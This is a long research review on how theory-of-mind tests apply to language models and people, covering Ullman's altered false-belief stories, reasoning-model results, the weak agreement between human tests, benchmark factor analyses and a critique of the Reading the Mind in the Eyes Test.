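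Kosinski first reported in February 2023 that GPT-3.5 could solve false-belief tasks. The same month, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made eight small changes to two of the stories, with each change making the original answer wrong. One story is about Sam's bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the other is about John, Mark and the cat. On the original versions, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer, "chocolate" or "basket", a probability of 98 or 99 percent.

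| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 still gave to the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes him | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on top of the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% |
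| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The figures hardly differ from those for the original stories, as if GPT-3.5 had ignored the changes. But they come from sentences about what the character believes or thinks. When Ullman instead used the sentence "She loves eating" for the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58 percent to 36. An earlier version of his paper had reported a wrong answer for this sentence too. He traced the difference to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which made chocolate the more likely answer, at 53 percent.

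Shapira and colleagues turned Ullman's changes into a larger set of altered items. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, by Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8 percent of the transparent-container items right. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50 percent, so both models were biased towards the answer that matched the label.

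### From a failed variant to a missing ability

Ullman concluded that models like GPT-3.5 had probably not learned anything like a theory of mind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone with a theory of mind would pass the altered items.
2. GPT-3.5 fails them.
3. So GPT-3.5 doesn't have a theory of mind.
4. So it must have passed the original items in some other way.

The second premise is mostly well supported, since Shapira and colleagues found the same failures in a larger set. The support is weaker for the transparent-bag test, where GPT-3.5 passed or failed depending on which sentence it had to complete.

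The first premise is an assumption about people, which Strachan and colleagues tested. They wrote three moved-object stories, each in a standard version and four altered ones, and gave them to 757 people, about 150 for each version. People also failed two of the altered versions, one in which the containers were transparent and one in which the object sat on top of them. In both, they tended to say that the character would look where she had left the object. They passed when someone had told the character about the move, and when the question was about the person who moved the object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the two versions that people failed, and also the one in which the character had been told.

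In both versions that people failed, the character can learn where the object is only after she comes back, so the official answer is debatable. In one story, Lucy returns to a kitchen where the juice is now in a glass-fronted cabinet, and the question is where she will look for it "when Lucy comes back home". She might well go to the old place before noticing the new one. Readers have also just learned that she doesn't know what happened while she was away, which is true but suggests the wrong answer.

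So the first premise, as stated, is false for two of the four changes that Strachan and colleagues tried. A weaker premise, that anyone with a theory of mind would do about as well as people do, might still be true. As Hu and colleagues point out, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did significantly worse than people on these items, so they wouldn't meet that standard either. But none of the 757 people read a story about a labelled bag, so there was still no human score for Ullman's best-known item.

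The last conclusion relies on an analogy with multiplication. Ullman argues that a machine that answers a hundred easy questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply. But many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Failure on a harder problem is good evidence that the machine has memorised answers only if solving it requires only the method being tested.

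The extra space comes closer to that standard than the transparent bag does. It adds nothing to understand or remember, and it can't affect what Sam believes, yet it changed GPT-3.5's preferred answer. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5's answers about Sam didn't depend on any stable view of what she believed. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4, which Ullman didn't test.

### Where the transparent bag goes wrong

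Pi and colleagues tried to find the step at which models fail. They took fourteen of Shapira and colleagues' transparent-container stories and spelled out one missing inference at a time. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model has to identify whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They gave each version 20 times to the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

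| What the story spells out | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

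GPT-4 had trouble getting from "Anna looks at the container" to "Anna knows what is in it". Telling it that anyone can see inside made no difference, so ignorance about clear plastic doesn't seem to be the problem. The distance that the extra sentence adds between the label and the question can't explain the improvement either, because the version about recognising the label is just as long and helped much less.

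Pi and colleagues think this counts against the idea that GPT-4 only matches patterns, since their reworded stories are no closer to the usual false-belief stories than the ones it failed. They also concede that the missing inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites their study as evidence that the errors come from gaps in knowledge of the world, but working out what someone knows from what they have looked at is closer to the ability the test is meant to measure than to an auxiliary demand. Saying in the story that Anna recognises the ice cream also almost gives the answer away. GPT-4's 90 percent therefore shows only that it could use a mental state it had been told about, without having to infer it.

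Their procedure meets the first condition for a fair test better than most because they registered the main analyses in advance. They later designed the versions about visualising the contents and recognising the label to check other explanations.

### How reasoning models do

Models that work through a problem before answering do much better. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Ian de Haan and colleagues wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's eight changes, in case the models had trained on his originals. They gave a full point for a right answer with sound reasoning and half a point for coming close or for correcting a mistake when asked to explain. Adding up their scores by type of change gives these totals:

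| Model | Container with a misleading label (8 items) | Moved object, character told about the move (2 items) | Moved object, character could see it on returning (4 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude without reasoning | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last column covers the same two changes that people failed on in Strachan and colleagues' study. In 2023, GPT-4 also failed when the character had been told about the move, which people could handle. The reasoning models don't make that mistake, so their remaining failures are mostly on the kinds of item that people also fail. This comparison is rough because there are only two stories for each change and no human scores on the new stories.

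Models may fail these items because of how the stories are worded, which could mislead people too. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail because the changes are trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. This explanation is weaker, because people also failed, and they can picture a kitchen with a glass-fronted cabinet.

The researchers attribute the overall improvement to greater robustness in finding the right answer, not to a new form of reasoning about minds. They rely partly on earlier work suggesting that training models to reason mainly helps them find solutions they could already sometimes reach. If that is right, an older model that failed an altered item may have had the ability but used it unreliably, and its failure would be weaker evidence that it lacked the ability.

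One example seems to support them. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude, run without reasoning, answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer and said that Jake had just put the toys in himself. But the question "Why?" may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong. Claude began its reply by agreeing that the user was right to question the answer, though the user had only asked for a reason.

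Because Ullman published his changes in 2023, passes on new stories built the same way have to count as some evidence of a theory of mind. Anyone who treated GPT-3.5's answer about the transparent bag as evidence against a theory of mind can't use that answer against a model that now gets such items right. Ullman also wrote that year that later models might pass his variants and that one could still doubt they had a theory of mind, because people also consider how an answer came about. He can't be accused of changing his terms afterwards, but on those terms more altered stories can't settle the matter, because only a failure would count as evidence.

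### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Researchers can also make a task harder by adding levels of belief. "Ana hopes that Ben believes that Carla wants Dev to think that Ella knows" has five. A study by Street and colleagues, circulated in 2024 and published in January 2026, found that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM reached adult or near-adult performance on such tasks, and that GPT-4 beat adults at the sixth level. Two studies from 2023 had less favourable results. Van Duijn and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed the standard second-order Sally-Anne task but not always a reworded one. In the other study, cited by Hu and colleagues, models' accuracy fell as the levels increased.

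As these tasks get deeper, they meet the fourth condition for a fair test less well, because adults start to fail. They also have trouble meeting the third condition, because each level gives the reader another name and verb to remember. Adults may fail at the sixth level because they lose track of the sentence, and GPT-4 may have beaten them because it had the whole text available rather than because it understood minds better.

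One remedy is to ask equally complicated questions about plain facts in the same story. De Haan and colleagues used such a test, the Imposing Memory test, with questions about mental states at levels two to five. All five models in the table above answered every question at the second, fourth and fifth levels correctly. At the third level, Claude with reasoning scored 100 percent, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini scored 75 percent, and R1 and Claude without reasoning scored 50 percent. If depth made these questions hard, the models should have made the most errors at the fifth level.

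The models made slightly more than twice as many errors on the mental-state questions as on the factual ones. The mental-state errors all fell on the same few questions, which may simply have been hard, so the difference may not reflect a particular weakness in reasoning about minds. However, one kind of mistake does look like a failure of theory of mind. When asked whether Hannah thought that Abi had gone home sick, a model answered "true" because Abi had in fact gone home sick.

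Another way to avoid the ceiling is to ask for probabilities instead of a single answer, as in the curse-of-knowledge experiment from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. GPT-4o-mini assigned the correct location a probability of only 12 to 35 percent, and often seemed to answer where the object could be rather than where the character believed it was. Adults also make errors on this task, so it can still separate a strong model from a weak one, but GPT-5 had already reached the top of the scale.

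*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) makes the test harder by requiring the test-taker to plan and act so that someone else comes to hold a particular belief. Some goals call for a true belief and others for a false one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success with a false-belief goal were about a sixth of its odds with a true-belief goal. At that ratio, a model that achieved 80 percent of the true-belief goals would achieve about 39 percent of the false-belief ones. People also found the false-belief goals significantly harder, so such a gap is not by itself a sign that the model lacks an ability people have.

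## Whether theory of mind tests agree with one another

Anyone who calls the Strange Stories a harder test than Sally-Anne assumes that both measure the same ability. Gernsbacher and Yergeau challenge that assumption with an argument from convergent validity:

1. If several tests measure one ability, their scores should correlate.
2. Scores on theory of mind tests barely correlate.
3. So the tests don't measure one ability.

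They also draw the stronger conclusion that this undermines the construct validity of theory of mind itself.

### How weak the correlations are

Their main evidence is the correlation between the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test, which averages 0.089 across 27 samples, meaning the tests share less than 1 percent of their variance. They report a 99.9 percent confidence interval of −.001 to .178, which just includes zero, but 99.9 percent is an unusually strict standard. The usual 95 percent interval, calculated from the same figures, would run from about .04 to .14, so the tests probably are correlated, but very weakly.

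For other pairs of tests, some studies found no significant correlation. These results are weaker evidence because some of the samples were small. A study of 50 people would miss a true correlation of .20 about seven times in ten.

*Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) is more encouraging. Yeung and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that used 75 measures with neurotypical adults, and found 93 correlations between measures. Of these, 63 reached .19, the median effect in research on individual differences. But that is a low threshold, since two tests that correlate at .19 share less than 4 percent of their variance. Yeung and colleagues also counted only the largest correlation when a study gave several for the same pair of tests.

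The two reviews disagree most clearly about whether the Eyes Test correlates with the faux pas test. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list six samples with no significant correlation, while Yeung and colleagues found a significant one in four of five studies. A list of null results can't show how often researchers find a correlation, and counting the largest result exaggerates the agreement between the tests. The average correlation of 0.089 avoids both problems, but it covers only one pair of tests.

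### Noise and easy questions

Researchers estimate how strongly two tests would correlate if both were perfectly reliable by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Yeung and colleagues report an average reliability of .68 for both the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test, so the observed correlation of .089 becomes .089 / √(.68 × .68), or about .13. If the two tests were equally reliable, their reliability would have to be as low as about .18 for the true correlation to reach .50.

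The figure of .13 is approximate because the reliabilities come from neurotypical adults, while the 27 samples also include children and autistic people. When Yeung and colleagues made the same correction for the eight most popular tests, the number of correlations that reached .19 rose only from 18 to 21 out of 27. They concluded that unreliability can't fully explain the weak agreement. The table shows some of the pairs. In the picture stories task, people put cartoon panels in order and answer questions about the characters.

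| Pair of tests | Correlations found | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes Test and picture stories | .43 to .54 | .65 to .81 |
| Eyes Test and Strange Stories | .14 to .42 | .21 to .62 |
| Eyes Test and faux pas test | .13 to .41 | .17 to .53 |
| Eyes Test and hinting task | .10 to .28 | .16 to .46 |
| Strange Stories and faux pas test | .11 | .14 |

The first row is an exception to the claim that the tests barely correlate, although it rests on only two studies.

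Easy tests also lower correlations. Suppose the ability that one test measures correlates at .50 with scores on a second test, but the first test is so easy that it only separates the 10 percent of adults who fail from the 90 percent who pass. If the ability follows a bell curve, the observed correlation between the two tests will be about .29. Neurotypical adults average 87 percent of the maximum score on the Strange Stories and 86 percent on the faux pas test, compared with 72 percent on the Eyes Test. About half of the measures with available scores had a ceiling effect on at least one part.

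Researchers designed most of these tests to compare groups, such as people with and without a diagnosis. Such a test works best when differences within each group are small, but this makes it poor at ranking people within a group. Ceiling effects might therefore make the tests appear to agree less than they do, and correcting for unreliability doesn't fully fix this. But even if easy questions had halved the correlation between the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test, undoing that effect would raise it to only about .26.

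### Language and general intelligence

Correlations can also be misleadingly high. If two tests each correlate at .50 with vocabulary, they will correlate with each other at .25 (.50 × .50) even if they have nothing else in common. *Seeing Through Other Eyes* describes adults' theory of mind scores as closely tied to vocabulary and executive control, so some of the agreement between tests may come from general ability. Gernsbacher and Yergeau note that the Strange Stories and the faux pas test do not correlate, particularly when researchers control for language comprehension.

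This criticism is hard to reconcile with the cited studies that attribute much of the variance in test scores to language. If the same language skills explained about 75 percent of the variance in Strange Stories scores and 50 percent in Eyes Test scores, that alone would make the two tests correlate at about 0.61 (√0.75 × √0.50). An average correlation of 0.089 means either that language usually matters much less than those studies suggest, or that the two tests require quite different language skills.

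There is also direct evidence that general ability doesn't fully explain the test results. In Montgomery and colleagues' study of undergraduates, the correlation between the Strange Stories and a nested false-belief task hardly fell after they adjusted for vocabulary and executive function. Yeung and colleagues found eight studies that checked whether Strange Stories results reflect more than verbal ability, intelligence, executive function or performance on control stories, and seven supported the test. The only such study of the Eyes Test did not support it.

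### Several abilities under one name

The usual reply to the argument is that theory of mind has several parts, so its tests need not agree closely. In *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a blog post about Gernsbacher and Yergeau's paper, Beals points out that recognising an emotion from someone's eyes, explaining a character's behaviour and noticing a social blunder are quite different activities, so she isn't surprised that people who are good at one are not always good at another. She thinks all the tests may still draw on an underlying social factor that is atypical in autism.

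Beals also examines the claim that even false-belief tasks can fail to correlate with one another. Of the three studies cited, she says, only one involves autistic people. It found no correlation between the Sally-Anne task, which has a story to follow and a simple question, and the Smarties task, which has no story but a more complicated question. Those differences could have affected the result. She is right that this is thin evidence about autism, but the other two studies, of people with learning disabilities and of ageing adults, are still relevant to whether the tests agree in general.

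Her one mistake is saying that Gernsbacher and Yergeau leave out the most closely related pair of tests, the Strange Stories and the faux pas test. They cite two samples, of 123 and 93 people, in which those tests were not significantly correlated. This result is a problem for her reply because both tests ask people to explain what characters in a short story know or feel. But both are very easy for neurotypical adults, which would lower the correlation.

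The larger difficulty is that defenders of the tests can explain away any low correlation by saying that theory of mind has several parts and that the tests measure different ones. *Measurement of mentalizing* (2025), a review of 57 text-based measures, sorts them by 18 components and by whose mind they concern, and no two measures overlap completely, so this explanation is always available. But if all the tests draw on one underlying factor, as Beals suggests, that factor should still produce some correlation between them.

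According to Yeung and colleagues, if theory of mind is a single ability with several parts, tests of the same part should correlate strongly, and tests of different parts should also correlate, though less strongly. For example, three tests of belief might correlate with one another at .60, as might three tests of emotion, while the belief tests might correlate with the emotion tests at .30. If the belief and emotion tests were almost uncorrelated with each other, "theory of mind" would be a name for two separate abilities.

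Researchers look for such patterns with factor analysis, which finds the smallest set of underlying dimensions, or factors, that can account for the correlations among many tests. Studies using such methods have found a single factor in early childhood, middle childhood and adolescence. When Yeung and colleagues wrote, nobody had done similar work with adults. Montgomery and colleagues have since found that three of their five tests group together, but five tests are too few to reveal several factors.

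The argument therefore shows that adult tests shouldn't be treated as interchangeable measures of one ability. It doesn't rule out theory of mind as a real ability, because some of the tests may be poor measures of it. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, say that researchers still debate whether it is a single thing.

### What an average over many tests means

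AI researchers often give a model a mixed set of tasks and report its average score. *CogToM*, for instance, has 46 types of task. An average over that many tasks can be very reliable even when the tasks correlate only weakly, so its reliability is no evidence that they measure one ability. If 46 tests correlated with one another at only .089, the reliability of their average would still be about .82 (46 × .089 / (1 + 45 × .089)).

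Averaging scores from theory of mind tests that measure different skills is like averaging a pupil's marks in French and swimming. The result can be useful for awarding a prize, but nobody should use it to predict how well the pupil speaks French. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) similarly warns against inferring a general theory of mind from tests that cover only part of it.

A high average score can hide specific weaknesses, as *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study gave five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 14 adults 137 questions about social situations in Chinese contexts. For each question, they ranked three possible responses from best to worst. The models averaged 75.1 percent and the adults 70.4 percent, and even the lowest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.7, was slightly above the human average. But all the models were weak on communication,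 particularly over several turns of conversation and when it involved nonverbal signals.

Someone choosing a model to run a support line would need to know about that weakness, which is not visible in the average. But it may not be specific to models, because the area where they did worst was also the hardest for people. The results for individual skills are also less certain, because Qi and colleagues divide the 137 questions among 34 narrow skills, or about four questions per skill.

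A model can also do well on one test of emotional skill and poorly on another. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2, in Chinese and English. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy on questions with right answers, but judges comparing the models' emotional conversations ranked it last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 ranked first in the English conversations, although its accuracy on the questions was only 47 percent.

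Their published scores allow a small test of convergence. Ranking the nine models on each part gives these correlations:

| Parts compared | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising obvious emotions and recognising hidden ones | .72 | .69 |
| Recognising hidden emotions and judging what is socially appropriate | .02 | .17 |
| Accuracy on all the questions and quality of conversation | −.30 | −.32 |

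Only the two similar tasks agree with each other, which is roughly what we would expect from the reply about parts. But the sample is only nine models, and only the correlations in the first row are large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance. The conversation ratings may also reflect style more than ability. GPT-5 tended to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then offer a list of solutions, and a developer could train it to respond differently without improving its understanding of anyone's feelings. Similarly, GPT-4's low faux pas score in Strachan and colleagues' study seems to have reflected reluctance to commit to an answer rather than a separate weakness in detecting faux pas.

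### Why a high correlation would not settle it

If researchers gave several theory of mind tests to a hundred models and the scores correlated at .80, this would be weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks. Larger and newer models improve on almost everything, so their scores on any two tests are likely to rise together. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary across children aged three to ten because both increase with age.

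Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured part of this effect on 19 difficult language and reasoning tasks, none of them a theory of mind test. The average correlation between tasks across models was .64, and it fell to .48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. A factor analysis of the original scores produced one dominant factor, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns therefore suspects that what other researchers have called a general ability of language models is largely a proxy for model size.

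The remaining .48 may not reflect a general ability either. Kearns controlled only for the number of parameters, and models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training text, which could raise or lower scores on many tasks together.

Other recent analyses also find one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, although a coding benchmark and a harder test of knowledge correlated at only .04. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a general factor, but reports that some correlations between benchmarks remain after accounting for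 it and reflect the benchmarks' content.

A separate social ability would have to appear in those leftover links, but most benchmarks are poorly suited to revealing it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate what 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks required. Most of the benchmarks hardly required reasoning about other minds, and a factor analysis of such benchmarks can't find a social ability even if one exists.

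In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 models' scores on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, one of which they labelled "social and ethical judgment". A task's loading on a factor is roughly its correlation with that factor. The highest loadings on the social factor were only .38, for a test about online comments, and .33, for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while several other factors had loadings above .80. Neither task is a theory of mind test, and a loading of .38 means that the factor accounts for about 14 percent of the variance in that task, which is poor evidence for a social ability.

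### What would count as a separate social ability

Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of a broad set of theory of mind tests across many models. *SocialArena* (2026) describes evaluations of models' social intelligence as fragmented, with each typically covering one or a few abilities. *CogToM* covers a broad range of tasks but tested only 22 models, whereas *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* states that a sound factor analysis requires more than 100. Models from the same developer also tend to share training data and methods, so a hundred models provide less independent evidence than a hundred people.

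Such a study would also need to include non-social tests. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) combines three theory of mind benchmarks with part of MMLU and factual questions about the same kind of story, which would be a suitable starting point. Researchers could then measure how much the social tests still agree after controlling for performance on the non-social tests.

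Suppose two theory of mind tests correlate at .80 across models. If each also correlates at .85 with a general reasoning test, their correlation after controlling for general reasoning is (.80 − .85²) / (1 − .85²), or about .28. If each correlates at only .60 with general reasoning, the remaining correlation is about .69. The second result would be much better evidence that the tests measure something specifically social, especially if they had different formats, since two sets of Sally-Anne stories might agree only because models have learned the usual plot.

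The result would also have to hold as new models appear. *General Scales* warns that factors found across models change when others join the sample. It proposes rating how much each question demands of an ability, from 0 to 5. A model's score for that ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no greater demand of any other kind. A social reasoning score calculated this way doesn't depend on the other models tested, but it does depend on the ratings being right, and there are few questions at the higher social levels.

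Correlations can't show that one ability produces the scores. A training experiment could provide stronger evidence, because researchers can change a model in ways they can't change a person. They might train a model on stories about mistaken beliefs, then test it on hints, faux pas and conversations, with equally difficult factual questions as a control. If its scores rose on all the social tests but not on the factual questions, that would be good evidence of a shared social ability. If it improved only on stories about mistaken beliefs, it probably learned only how to handle that kind of story.

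## The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

The Eyes Test, which barely correlates with the Strange Stories, is the test that researchers have examined most closely. More than 1,500 studies have used it, in at least 39 languages, according to *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust than we thought* (Young, 2025). The US National Institute of Mental Health endorses it as a "current best option" for assessing how well someone understands mental states. *Sex and age differences in "theory of mind" across 57 countries*, which analyses the scores of 312,739 people, calls it a performance task of theory of mind. Researchers also give it to AI models that accept images, and GPT-4o scores well above the average person.

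### How the answer key was made

The 1997 version, which had 25 items with two opposite words for each photograph, proved too easy. For the 2001 version, the researchers took photographs of eyes from magazines, picked a target word for each, and added three wrong words with a similar emotional tone. According to The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, they then showed each item to eight judges and kept it if at least five chose the target and no more than two chose the same wrong word. If an item failed, they changed the words and tried again with new judges, until 40 items had passed. Four of those then failed with a larger sample of 225 adults, nearly half of whom were Cambridge undergraduates.

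Eight people guessing at random would pass an item less than 3 percent of the time, so the judges' agreement probably wasn't luck. But the researchers could keep changing the words until most judges preferred the target, and they never asked the judges to supply their own word. The procedure shows that the target is the most popular of four words, which doesn't establish that the person in the photograph felt that way.

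The test's creators described their cutoffs as arbitrary, and some items don't meet them in other samples. Higgins, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test shows poor psychometric properties*, gave the test to 1,181 adults who roughly matched the US population. On eight of the 36 items, more than a quarter of participants chose the same wrong word, and on two of those eight, fewer than half chose the target word.

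### Whether the items belong together

A total score measures a single ability only if the items have something in common. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer across items. Higgins and colleagues cite a pooled analysis with an alpha of .73 for the Eyes Test, and found .75 in their own sample. *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test*, an Italian study of 200 students, reports an alpha of only .605 but a good retest reliability of .833, which means that people who do well once tend to do well again.

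An alpha of .75 is less impressive than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of items. With 36 items, an average correlation of about .08 between items is enough to produce it (.75 / (36 − 35 × .75)). Higgins and colleagues, using a method designed for right-or-wrong answers, estimated the average at .13, below the recommended minimum of .15. Even items with the same target word correlated weakly, at .10 for the two "cautious" photographs and .32 for the two "preoccupied" ones.

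Factor analyses have mostly failed to find a clear structure. A common statistical rule gave 12 factors in the American sample, but seven contained only one item. A simpler solution had three recognisable factors (thoughtful, negative and flirtatious expressions), but it explained only 20 percent of the variance and left out nine items. Higgins and colleagues wondered whether people with many autistic traits approach the test differently from people with few, which could have obscured the structure, but analysing the two groups separately made the fit worse.

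The Italian study did support a single factor. But in 2025, Higgins and other colleagues analysed nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each, and Young reports that a single factor didn't account well for the scores in any of them. Eight items were easy for people in every dataset, but people disagreed considerably about the answers to many of the others.

A test can be useful without having a single factor, but many researchers treat the Eyes Test as a measure of one specific ability. The nine datasets left out people with clinical diagnoses, so they can't show how the test works for autistic people.

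### A dispute over the evidence

In 2024, Higgins and three colleagues published a review of 1,461 studies that had used the test. They looked for six kinds of evidence: agreement among items, retest reliability, factor structure, correlations with related measures, low correlations with unrelated ones, and differences between groups. Sixty-three percent of the studies reported none of these, and the evidence in the rest was often poor. In The Transmitter, the reviewers urged researchers and clinicians to stop using the test.

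Murphy and Hall defended the test the same year. They argued that the reviewers had confused poor reporting with poor validity, and had given too much weight to the test's internal structure and too little to how its scores relate to other measures. In their view, the evidence generally supports the test as a measure of emotion recognition. The reviewers stood by their recommendation in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2025), replying that they had considered both kinds of evidence, along with what the items require people to do.

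Murphy and Hall are right about reporting. The 63 percent figure describes researchers' reporting habits, and a study that reports no reliability may still have used a reliable test. The factor analyses raise a separate problem that better reporting wouldn't fix. Even if Murphy and Hall are right about everything, they have defended the test only as a measure of emotion recognition, and many of its users claim much more for it.

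Other defenders point to differences in scores between groups. *Reading the Eyes in VR* (2026), which still uses the test, cites the argument that the test is useful at group level within its intended scope. But the cause of those differences is unclear. People with schizophrenia, anorexia or a brain injury also tend to score lower, and these conditions can affect much more than theory of mind. Some autistic people find looking at eyes uncomfortable. In the American sample, people who were more comfortable looking at the photographs scored slightly higher (correlation of .19).

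The reviewers also think the argument from autism is circular. Researchers cite autistic people's lower scores to show that the test measures theory of mind, then cite the same scores to show that autistic people have a theory of mind deficit. One way to avoid this circularity is to find independent evidence of what the test measures.

### Recognising an emotion

You can see that a man looks worried without knowing what he is worried about or what he believes. In *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016) asked whether the Eyes Test measures only this kind of recognition. Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing emotions, often occurs with autism. According to Higgins and colleagues, the 2016 study found that alexithymia predicted people's scores better than an autism diagnosis did. If so, autistic people's low scores may have more to do with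 recognising emotions than with theory of mind.

The American sample only partly supports this. Eyes Test scores were related to all three parts of an alexithymia questionnaire, but not to the total score on a questionnaire about autistic traits. However, contrary to Higgins and colleagues' prediction, alexithymia was also related to scores on the theory of mind questions in the story-based Imposing Memory test. A link with alexithymia therefore can't show that a test measures emotion recognition alone. Stronger evidence comes from the pooled analysis, in which Eyes Test scores were more closely related to tests of emotion perception than to other theory of mind tests.

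Under a broad definition of theory of mind, naming an emotion counts as attributing a mental state, and some of the target words, such as "preoccupied" and "fantasizing", describe thinking more than feeling. But the test only requires people to choose a label. They don't have to work out why the man is preoccupied or what he will do next, whereas the Sally-Anne task requires a prediction and the Strange Stories require an explanation.

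### Knowing the words

The answer choices include words such as "aghast" and "despondent", and the test comes with a glossary for people who don't know them. In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) looked for a shorter, internally consistent set of items. Scores on this short form were strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately related to emotion perception. The items may therefore be consistent with each other partly because they test word knowledge.

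In people, this mainly affects how to interpret low scores, since someone may read the face correctly but not know the word for it. It also complicates comparisons between people and language models, which rarely lack the vocabulary. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models averaged 81 percent on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56 percent for people. If people lose marks on the Eyes Test because of hard words and a model doesn't, part of any lead the model has comes from vocabulary.

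*Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* (Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues, 2024) introduced a newer version of the test, which replaced the original's all-white faces with a more diverse set of 37 colour photographs. It also used simpler words, and based the correct answers on the mental state each person was posing. If vocabulary explained most of a model's lead over people, the lead should shrink on this version. GPT-4o's lead was 19 percentage points on the original and 21 on the multiracial version, so vocabulary probably isn't the main reason for it. This is weak evidence, because the two versions differ in other ways too.

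### Picking the least bad word

About 70 percent of people's answers on the standard test match the target answer. In 2019, researchers showed people the same photographs without the answer options and let them answer in their own words. Fewer than 10 percent of the answers were similar in meaning to the target, and only 40 percent matched it in being positive, negative or neutral.

The 10 percent figure is somewhat unfair to the test. A face can fit many descriptions, and people often recognise a good word they wouldn't have thought of. The 40 percent figure is more damaging, because a match requires only rough agreement about whether the person looks happy, unhappy or neither. Guessing at random among those three categories would match 33 percent of the time.

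One item shows how people can agree on an answer that few would have given freely. In a 2011 study, people who rated the photograph without seeing any options found its expression positive on average. The four options, "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", are all negative. Many people still choose "distrustful", the official answer, and The Transmitter suggests that they may be picking the least bad word.

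This can have a large effect on scores. Suppose someone recognises the right word on 18 of the 36 items. On the other 18, she can rule out two words and guesses between the remaining two. She will average 18 + 9 = 27, slightly above the general population's average in the 2001 study.

### How models score

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 26 and 27 out of 36 in two attempts, close to the human average in the 2001 study. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions From Visual and Textual Data* reports these results and treats scores below 22 as a sign of significant impairment. That cutoff is hard to defend because the American sample averaged 23.5 with a standard deviation of 5.5, so about a third of ordinary American adults would count as impaired.

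Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, tested GPT-4o in February 2025 and compared its results with existing data from thousands of people. They also combined the answers of groups of people, and of repeated runs of GPT-4o, by voting on each item.

| Version of the test | Average person | Average GPT-4o run | People voting | GPT-4o runs voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
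| Original | 71% | 90% | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| Multiracial | 62% | 83% | 96.0% | 92.4% |

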